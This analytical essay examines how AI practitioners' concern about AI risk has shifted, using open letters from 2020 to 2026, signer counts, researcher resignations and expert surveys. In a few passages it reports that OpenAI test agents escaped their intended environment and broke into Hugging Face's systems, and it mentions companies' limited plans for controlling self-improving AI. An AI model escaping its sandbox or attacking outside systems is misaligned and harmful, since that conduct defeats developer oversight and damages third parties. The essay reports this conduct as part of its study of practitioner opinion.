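In June 2020 more than 1,000 researchers and other experts asked the publisher Springer Nature not to publish a study that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and to condemn such research in general. The publisher replied that it had already rejected the paper. Few of the signers worked on crime prediction, so they risked little by signing.

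Some 2,695 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter protesting against Timnit Gebru's departure from the company in December 2020. They demanded a commitment to academic freedom and an explanation of why managers had objected to a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. Google promised a review and later changed some of its procedures, but Gebru did not return. The employees who signed made up about 2% of Alphabet's staff and were criticising their own managers by name.

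### Two very different statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. The list eventually passed 30,000 names, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, though early versions contained false signatures, including one in LeCun's name. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no company paused its work because of the letter.

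Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some early signers why they had signed. Few had expected a six-month pause. Many wanted to draw attention to the race between companies, and some did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Gebru and her co-authors criticised the letter for concentrating on imagined future dangers instead of the harm companies were already doing.

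In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three companies signed. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah as signers from Anthropic's leadership.

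These executives probably did not become much more afraid of AI between March and May. The March letter would have stopped their companies' most important work, whereas the May statement required nothing of anyone. A letter's wording can therefore determine who signs it even when opinions stay the same. The effect of the May statement is hard to judge because it made no specific request that governments could grant or refuse. It probably made extinction a more respectable subject for them, and they discussed extreme risks at a summit in Britain that November.

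### A right to warn

The letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, had only 13 signers, 11 of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, tolerate open criticism, and not punish employees who go public after other channels fail.

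All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared retaliation. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI had already backed away from such agreements in May, after journalists exposed them. In 2025 California passed a law protecting employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The letter was one of several influences on that law, but it gave legislators a clear account of the problem.

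Thirteen signers cannot represent the opinions of several thousand people. But each signature is much better evidence of conviction than one on the statement about extinction, because these signers were challenging companies that could retaliate against them.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had hacked another company, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement on automated AI research. The number of signers later reached 1,171.

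*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says that society may need more time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governmental "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They give no examples, but the tools would presumably include ways to check that a rival had slowed down.

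The AI staff do not ask anyone to pause or slow AI now, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They also do not propose a speed limit, a date, or a test for deciding when to use the tools for pacing AI. They make no commitment about their own work and ask nothing of their employers. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), therefore goes too far, because someone can support developing a way to slow AI without wanting to use it yet.

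The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial copy of the list made on the day of publication, counts 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly half of the signers from these four companies worked at Anthropic. Most of those who gave a job title were researchers or engineers, but a recruiter, a public-sector sales executive and a content producer also signed.

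Many signers risked little. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. Some may even have felt pressure to sign. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) withheld their names, perhaps because they feared trouble at work or disliked publicity.

Some signers added comments, which show that people with different opinions signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow a "deadly race". Laura Weidinger of Google worried that a mindless race would prevent society from deciding how to introduce AI in the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought American support was essential to the liberties of the free world. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate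 voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to ABC7. Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

The government was much less receptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not. This does not quite answer the signers, who also thought that nobody would slow down alone and so had asked for an international effort rather than an American pause. But Bessent's reply suggests that the administration had little interest in making such an effort possible.

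### Signers as a share of staff

The significance of more than a thousand signers depends on how many people could have signed. The table shows signers as a share of total staff for letters where the employer publishes a reliable headcount. Shares for 2026 letters use headcounts from the end of 2025.

| Letter | Employer | Signers | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | About 4,000 | 85,050 | 4.7% |
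| Gebru's departure, 2020 | Google | 2,695 | About 135,000 | 2.0% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Google | 191 | About 190,000 | 0.1% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Meta | 62 | About 79,000 | 0.1% |

Google's employees were more than 40 times as likely to sign the Maven letter as the 2026 statement, but that ratio doesn't measure how much they cared about weapons. The Maven letter circulated inside Google for weeks and concerned a decision that Google could reverse. The 2026 statement was for employees of frontier AI companies, and most people at Google work on advertising, cloud computing, phones and other products. If 5,000 Google employees worked on frontier AI and all 191 signers were among them, about 4% of that group would have signed.

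There are no reliable headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a brief article on a curated news site, put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 5,000 in June, which would mean about 11% signed. The company was growing fast, and with 7,000 employees the share would be 8%. For OpenAI, any headcount between 4,000 and 8,000 gives a share between 4% and 8%. Signers were therefore probably a minority at both companies, even though both had endorsed the statement.

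That does not mean that most employees disagreed with it. Three things have to happen before somebody signs: the person hears about the statement in time, agrees with it, and decides to add a name. Suppose that 60% of a company's staff heard about it, 90% of those agreed, and 20% of those who agreed signed. The share of signers would be

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 10.8%.

Now suppose that 90% heard about it, only 15% of those agreed, and 80% of those who agreed signed. The share would again be

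0.90 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 10.8%.

The two companies' lists of signers would be equally long, even though almost everyone who knew about the statement supported it in the first company and hardly anyone did in the second. Some people who did not sign may have wanted something stronger, such as an immediate pause, while others may have thought that any talk of slowing down would help China. Some signers may have agreed with only part of the text.

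Street protests provide even less information about practitioners, because there is no list of the participants' names and employers. For example, demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, according to a photograph caption in Huo (2026), *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and had signed the July statement. He now wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

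The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon urged other researchers to think about the consequences of their work and to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". He did not demand a particular law or policy. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race.

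His criticism was narrower than many headlines implied. According to The Next Web, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners.

Coxon told Axios that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before his equity would have vested. The value of the equity he gave up was unknown but potentially large, because the company was about to go public. He still held equity in OpenAI.

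Several colleagues publicly supported Coxon without resigning themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

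These statements are more informative than signatures because Hubinger gave a number and a time limit and admitted something awkward about his employer. But all four men specialise in safety, already the most worried part of the profession. Anyone at Anthropic who thought Coxon was wrong had good reason to keep quiet, since a public argument with a departing colleague would have attracted attention just before the share sale. The replies therefore show that Coxon's fear was not eccentric among the company's safety researchers, but not how many engineers or product managers shared it.

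*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. An Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to a second-hand account in ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

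Others had left over similar concerns, often from more senior positions. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had co-led its alignment work with him, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he said its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

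The size of the audience changed far more than the message. Lichtenberg reports about 1 million views for Sharma's post and 6.1 million for Leike's, while Axios reports more than 115 million for Coxon's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were more willing to listen to warnings about AI. He also describes how a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. View counts are therefore some evidence of the public's mood but almost no evidence of opinion inside the companies.

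Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the resignation, and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for colleagues. But Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, so the resignation may have brought more attention to an existing campaign.

A few resignations are also weak evidence of a trend. If a company grows from 1,000 to 5,000 employees and one in a thousand leaves in protest each year, protest resignations rise from one to five a year even if nobody's attitude changes. Leaving also doesn't always mean rejecting frontier AI. Leike went on to work at Anthropic, and in 2026 he signed Pacing the Frontier.

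### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for regulation that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power.

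*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers based the charges partly on Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

The list is a poor guide to practitioners' opinions. The statement's website showed 92 names, and only about a quarter belong to people who research or build AI, even counting former company staff and heads of AI safety organisations. The others include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the novelist Joanne Harris, a former prime minister of Nepal and at least ten mathematicians. Nobody on the list gives a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. For most of them, criticising Anthropic carried little professional risk, and a few worked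 for companies or causes that might benefit if it looked bad.

The practitioners who did sign had very different reasons, and not all of them worry about extinction. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and Thomas Dietterich, who has criticized the AI Impacts survey's focus on existential risk. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, admitted that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They could all sign because the statement attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic, so even someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can object to a company that preaches about it while racing ahead.

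The signers did not request a law, a pause or a change in a particular policy in the statement, so it is unclear what would count as success. If they wanted to discourage investors, they acted very late, a day before the shares went on sale on the open market.

### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Critics have long suspected that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in. Leading companies might also want rules that burden smaller competitors, and a coordinated slowdown could preserve their lead. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

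Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This criticism is more concrete and stronger than the charge of advertising, because it compares what a company asks for with what it does when a legislature proposes something similar.

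Coxon anticipated the suspicion, writing in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." He later told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which is a good reason to doubt that he was promoting the company. His remaining equity in OpenAI could give him a motive to harm Anthropic, but that doesn't convincingly explain his behaviour, because he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

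Employees who signed in July cannot give the same answer, because many of them still owned shares, but they can point out that a real slowdown would delay the products that make those shares valuable. The 2023 statement also supports the executives among them. Amodei, Kaplan and Olah signed it more than three years before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so they did not invent their fears for that sale. But Anthropic was also raising money from private investors in 2023.

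The signers' main defence is that a company can't solve a shared problem alone. They argue that if Anthropic slows down and OpenAI does not, Anthropic loses its influence and the danger remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing for its share sale as taking a similar position. On his reading, the company would let evaluators work inside it but would pace development only if the whole industry did. He also reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan.

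This defence is coherent but very convenient, because it lets a company warn about a race while continuing to run in it, as long as at least one competitor does the same. The test is whether companies support binding rules that apply equally to all of them, so evidence about their lobbying matters more than any signature. Sincerity and self-interest can also coexist. An engineer may sincerely fear that AI will kill people, think her employer is the most careful of the companies, and become rich if she is right about her employer.

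### From weapons to loss of control

The subjects of protest have changed over time, though they overlap a good deal:

| Period | Main subject | Who signed | Whom they addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Autonomous weapons; research on beneficial AI | Mostly academics and the public | Governments and researchers |
| 2018 | Military work | Google employees | Their employer |
| 2020 | Discrimination and academic freedom | Researchers and Google employees | A publisher and an employer |
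| 2023 | Control of advanced AI; extinction | Academics, executives and the public | AI companies and governments |
| 2024 | Freedom to report risks | Current and former employees | AI companies |
| July 2026 | Automated AI research | Frontier company employees and executives | The US government |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's conduct | Mostly people outside frontier companies | The public |

People who protested against weapons and surveillance mostly objected to what AI's owners wanted to use it for. The signers in July 2026 feared that AI would develop in ways its makers could not understand or control. An employer can answer the first objection by cancelling a contract, as Google did. But it cannot remove the second danger by stopping its own work if its competitors carry on, so employees understandably turned to the government. This change in concerns also made protest more comfortable,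 because employees and executives could sign the same letter.

The sequence exaggerates the change in practitioners' concerns. The research agenda of January 2015 already included the control of advanced AI, and employees were still protesting about weapons and surveillance in February 2026. The sequence also reflects the organisers' concerns. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organised five of these letters, and both groups exist largely because their founders worry about catastrophe. A union or a civil rights group with the same money and contacts might have produced letters about jobs or policing, and many of the same researchers might have signed them.

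## Explanations for the changes

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' concern about safety and their forecasts of human-level machines changed at different times. Support for giving safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, while the expected date of human-level machines moved by only a year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By October 2023 the expected date had moved 13 years earlier, but support for safety research and estimates of extinction risk had hardly risen. If researchers worry because they think powerful AI is near, their concern and their forecasts should have moved together.

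Besides faster progress, four things could have changed attitudes: harm that AI had already done, persuasion by respected colleagues and well-funded organisations, pressure from employers and governments, and the arrival of new researchers with different opinions. The table lists the main possible causes by date.

| Period | Main change in the AI Impacts survey | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
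| Mid-2016 to mid-2022 | More support for safety research | The Gender Shades study, GPT-3, more funding for AI safety, the Google dismissals, about five times as many conference authors |
| Mid-2022 to October 2023 | Human-level AI expected sooner | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton's warning, two open letters, cuts to ethics teams |
| Since October 2023 | No published wave | Progress towards automated AI research, the end of Google's weapons pledge, AI agents breaking into outside systems |

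The first period is six years long and includes almost every possible cause. The 2019 survey might narrow them down, because support for safety research had already reached 68% by then. If that figure is comparable, GPT-3 and the Google dismissals came after nearly all of the rise, so they can't have caused it. But the 2019 questionnaire described safety research in a more appealing way, so this is only weak evidence.

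### Harm that has already happened

If documented harm changes attitudes, concern should rise soon after a well-publicised case, and mainly about the kind of harm involved.

The best-known early case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Many engineers had known of the problem only through complaints, and the study gave them error rates, a kind of evidence they already trusted.

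A year later, conference authors rated bias in criminal justice among the most important problems for governments and companies to manage. The AAAI panel's 2009 report had not mentioned biased algorithms. This change fits the explanation, but nobody had asked researchers the same question before 2018. ProPublica had also already published a famous investigation of biased risk scores for criminal defendants in 2016, so Gender Shades may have added to a concern that was growing anyway.

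Concern about bias is also a poor explanation for the rise in support for safety research. In 2023, AI Impacts told half its respondents that safety research included work on bias, and that half did not support such research more than the other half did. Some respondents may have already assumed it was included, but the result provides no evidence that concern about bias led them to support safety research.

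The break-ins of 2026 are different because they involved AI systems acting outside their developers' control, as people who fear a catastrophe had warned. Axios reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier development. At The Curve, an October gathering in Berkeley of AI researchers, executives, activists and politicians, the writer Eli Pariser found that the incident seemed to have been a turning point. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026), he reports that one AI company leader said it had substantially increased his concern that the companies would lose control.

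That is rare evidence of a person changing his mind and saying why, but it comes from one anonymous man at an event for people already interested in the subject. Many experts were worried before they heard about the break-in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in many fields, gave 70%. A year before the break-in, 20 of 25 researchers interviewed had called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

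The break-in therefore probably strengthened an existing fear and made it easier to voice. It cannot have created the fear.

### Faster progress than researchers expected

Researchers have badly underestimated some kinds of progress. In the 2023 survey, respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced a proof of a Millennium Prize problem less than three years later. Grace and colleagues report that the same respondents gave AI an even chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years.

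Such surprises should make people more worried if they had been counting on having plenty of time. Some of the surprise came before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues found that conference authors in 2019 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas researchers in 2016 had expected it by 2059. The forecast for human-level AI was almost the same in both surveys. Researchers could therefore have become more impressed by AI, and more supportive of safety research, without changing when they expected it to match people at everything.

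The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the year after ChatGPT's release, when researchers moved their expected dates much earlier but did not become more pessimistic about the outcome. Some of the shift in dates may also have reflected a change of mood. The expected date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved an average of only one year earlier, and 11 moved later. But many of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier.

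Researchers who start to expect human-level AI sooner may also need time to conclude that it is more dangerous. Someone who expected it in 2060 could leave its risks to the next generation, and might not think about them until a few years after changing the date to 2047. No published wave of the AI Impacts survey is recent enough to show whether this happened.

The fear of automated AI research appears to be newer, at least outside the safety community. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the same 20% chance to explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. In 2025, most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed described a fairly specific route, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of AI research, and finally runs whole research projects. Four said the measure to watch was the length of task AI could complete,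 which they expected to grow from an hour or two to more than 40 hours.

The participants' fears were partly about secrecy. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for their own use. Twelve mentioned the advantage of withholding such a system from competitors, and ten said a company with limited computing power might prefer to use it for its own research. The most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up in secret. Greater capability and the way companies compete both contribute to these worries.

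By October 2026, most of the people Pariser spoke to at The Curve seemed to think AI would begin improving itself in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. A friend at a major AI company told him the companies had plans for controlling their systems for the next 14 months, but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that". These people expect powerful AI soon and are frightened of it, which fits the explanation. But they chose to attend the event, and there is no record of what they thought in 2023.

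The events of early September 2026 show why the effects of progress and harm on attitudes are hard to separate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said three days later that it had built an "automated research intern", and announced the mathematical proof on 8 September. The Hugging Face break-in was still recent. During this period, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly for much longer. Two days later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A survey at the end of the month could have found a rise in concern, but it could not have attributed the rise to any one of these events. Researchers who spoke to Huo instead blamed the companies' preoccupation with racing each other while safety fell behind.

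### Hinton, other respected figures and organised persuasion

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks on which modern AI depends, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he used to think that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. The latest chatbots had impressed him. He had also come to think that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, because thousands of copies can share what each learns.

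There is no sign that Hinton's change of view influenced the typical conference author. The AI Impacts survey opened five months later, after two open letters signed by many other well-known researchers, and found no rise in estimates of extinction risk. If researchers follow respected colleagues, a rise would be expected, because few people in the field had more authority than Hinton. He may still have made fears of extinction more respectable to discuss, or changed the minds of a few influential people.

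Hinton is also a doubtful example of influence as a separate cause, because he said that progress in AI had changed his mind. If a colleague then became worried because of him, both influence and progress played a part.

Other senior researchers have become more involved with the subject. In September 2026, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Eric Horvitz were among the co-authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Horvitz had convened and chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and one of its subgroups had wanted to reassure the public about the idea. His co-authorship shows that he now treated it as a serious research topic. It does not prove that he changed his mind, because a researcher can study a possibility without expecting it.

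Experiments suggest that arguments alone have little effect on people with settled views. In Field's 2025 survey, respondents found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing of the four texts used. But those who read a dramatic forecast of superintelligence reacted much like those who read a magazine article that never mentioned superintelligence. The Harvard event had a larger effect on newcomers. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, the average estimate of existential risk rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Most of the audience were not AI practitioners, the expert group was tiny, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the paper.

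If practitioners respond in the same way, organised persuasion should work best on students and people who have just entered the field. Organisations concerned about AI safety have directed money roughly towards these groups, through fellowships, courses and research grants. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, also gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then still a small non-profit. The growth of this funding fits the rise in support for safety research before 2022.

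But donors and fellowships also attract people who are already worried about AI risk. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, and ask both groups for their views several years later. If the fellows were much more concerned, the fellowship would probably be the reason.

The same network funded the 2023 AI Impacts survey and Field's 2025 survey, and Field and colleagues found some interviewees through a safety training programme. This matters little for a survey sent to every author at a conference, but more for interviews, because the network can more easily find people it has already persuaded.

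### Employers and politics

Employers decide which research to pay for, which papers staff may publish and whether anyone has the job of raising ethical objections. These decisions can change what practitioners say and do without changing what they believe.

Many researchers had already moved into companies before the surveys began. By 2016 Google DeepMind employed at least 144 researchers and had hired about two thirds of them straight from universities, according to an estimate by *Nature* that Work cites. Almost none of Work's interviewees minded this movement into industry. In 2023 researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, which suggests that working for a company does not make researchers less worried about AI. Where researchers work seems to have more influence on how they judge companies. University experts in the Pew survey were much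 more likely than company experts to doubt that companies would use AI responsibly.

Google's treatment of two researchers showed how an employer can discourage criticism. In November 2020 managers asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw her paper on large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says the company fired her. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru, searched her own work messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

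These events could have silenced some employees and made others more determined. Many Google staff signed the protest letter about Gebru, and ethics workers still mentioned her in interviews two years later. But nobody surveyed company researchers on the same questions before and after, so the effect on their opinions is unknown.

Companies then began to cut their ethics teams. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter laid off most of its machine learning ethics team that November, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020. A reorganisation left it with seven, and the company laid them off in March 2023. Meta broke up its separate Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI. Some of these cuts were part of much larger layoffs, and Microsoft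 kept other staff who worked on responsible AI, but the teams had shrunk just as the companies were rushing to release chatbots.

Public concern about catastrophe was growing while companies cut their support for ethics work. Microsoft's layoffs became known in the same month as the letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Meta broke up its team six months after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction. Concern about catastrophe and institutional support for ethics work can therefore move in opposite directions. Estimates of extinction risk do not capture the cuts, and a researcher who only counted ethics staff might have concluded that the industry was becoming less worried about AI.

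Critics who spoke to Scientific American would say that the cuts to ethics teams are connected to the growth of work on catastrophic risk, because talk of speculative dangers distracts society from present harms. The timing fits, but there is no evidence that companies moved money from one to the other. A simpler explanation is that ethics staff delay products, and executives became less willing to accept delays once they were racing competitors. Research on controlling AI also has commercial uses, so a company can expand that research and cut its ethics team for the same commercial reason.

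Politics has had a similar effect. When Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models free of what he called ideological bias, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. The order gave companies that sell to the government a reason to say less about discrimination.

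Google's reversal on weapons is poor evidence that its staff changed their minds, since DeepMind employees protested against military work before and after it. Executives, who answer to shareholders and governments, made the decision.

### New people with different opinions

The arrival of new researchers can produce a large composition effect. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers, 40% of whom are concerned about AI. They are joined by 200 newcomers, of whom 70% are concerned. The overall share is now

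(100 × 40% + 200 × 70%) / 300 = (40 + 140) / 300 = 60%.

The share has risen by 20 points, though nobody has changed their mind. The rise equals the newcomers' share of the field multiplied by the difference between their opinions and those of the people already there, which here is two thirds of 30 points.

Machine learning has grown even faster than this. In 2016, AI Impacts invited 1,634 authors from the two leading conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors, about 4,271 people, so the full number was around 8,500. Even if all the 2016 authors were still publishing, at least four in five of the 2022 authors were new to the list.

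This growth could account for the whole rise in support for safety research before ChatGPT. If 49% of the original authors still wanted more of it, the newcomers' share would have to be about 73% to produce the overall figure of 68%:

20% × 49% + 80% × 73% = 68%.

The real gap between the generations was probably smaller than these 24 points. In 2023, respondents with at least 20 years in their field were ten points less likely than all respondents to give an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. If the gap on safety research was also about ten points, newcomers would explain around eight points of the 19-point change, and some of the older researchers must have changed their minds. This estimate is rough because the two questions differ and most people who published in 2015 had less than 20 years' experience by 2022.

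An influx of newcomers cannot explain the change in timelines after ChatGPT. The largest known difference between groups in 2023 was that respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others. Even if their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points in a year, the average forecast would have moved by only about two years. It moved by 13 years, so many people must have changed their forecasts.

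New arrivals can also be *less* concerned than the people they join. A 1990 survey of more than 700 neural network researchers compared people who had entered the field before a wave of hype with those who entered during it. The later group cared more about recent successes, available funding and financial rewards, and less about whether the subject was intellectually compelling. If today's boom has attracted similar people, they may be hiding a rise in concern among researchers who were already in the field. At frontier AI companies, newcomers may instead raise the average level of concern, because researchers who take self-improving AI seriously tend to move there from universities. But some of the most worried employees then resign, which lowers the average again.

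### What a panel study would add

In the example of the 300 researchers, a panel study of the original 100 would find 40% concerned both times, showing that newcomers caused the rise. If the share among the original 100 had instead risen to 60%, some of them must have changed their minds. Surveying a new sample each time cannot distinguish the two cases, because the later survey would find 60% in both.

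The only panel in the AI Impacts series, 49 people whose forecasts could be matched in 2019, was far too small to reliably detect a moderate change in its members' views. If 20% of them had started to want more safety research since the last survey and 10% had stopped wanting it, the net rise would be ten points, but the margin of error would be about 15 points. With 500 people, the margin would be about five.

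Even a panel can show *why* people changed their minds only if it surveys them often enough to separate the effects of the likely causes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to doing this than any earlier survey. It is designed to run for three years and had completed nine waves by June 2026, so it could date a change in opinion to within a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the panel repeated a question, which was about how AI will affect society by 2040 and was originally asked in the summer of 2025.

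The panel is a limited guide to practitioners' attitudes because its experts are a selected group and its questions are mostly about what will happen, seldom about what companies or researchers ought to do. Its forecasts can also be misread. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded a result that it had presented as the probability of rapid progress. Experts had been estimating what share of the panel would judge progress to have been rapid by 2030, and their average estimate was 23%. A rise in that number could reflect a change in experts' views about AI, or only a change in how they expected other panelists to judge it.

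A better panel would recruit a random sample of conference authors and company staff, add newcomers every year, and ask the same questions about catastrophe, present harms and trust in employers. It should also ask people what changed their minds, though they may not know. Comparing people who change jobs with similar people who stay could separate an employer's effect from the effect of events everyone hears about. The panel could not separate causes that occur in the same week, as they did in September 2026.

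## Whether stated concern predicts behaviour

A practitioner who tells an interviewer she is worried about AI may later refuse a project, argue in a meeting, change jobs or carry on as before. Psychologists have compared people's intentions with their actions for about fifty years, mostly in studies of exercise, diet and other health habits. Their results give a rough idea of how well stated concern about AI predicts behaviour.

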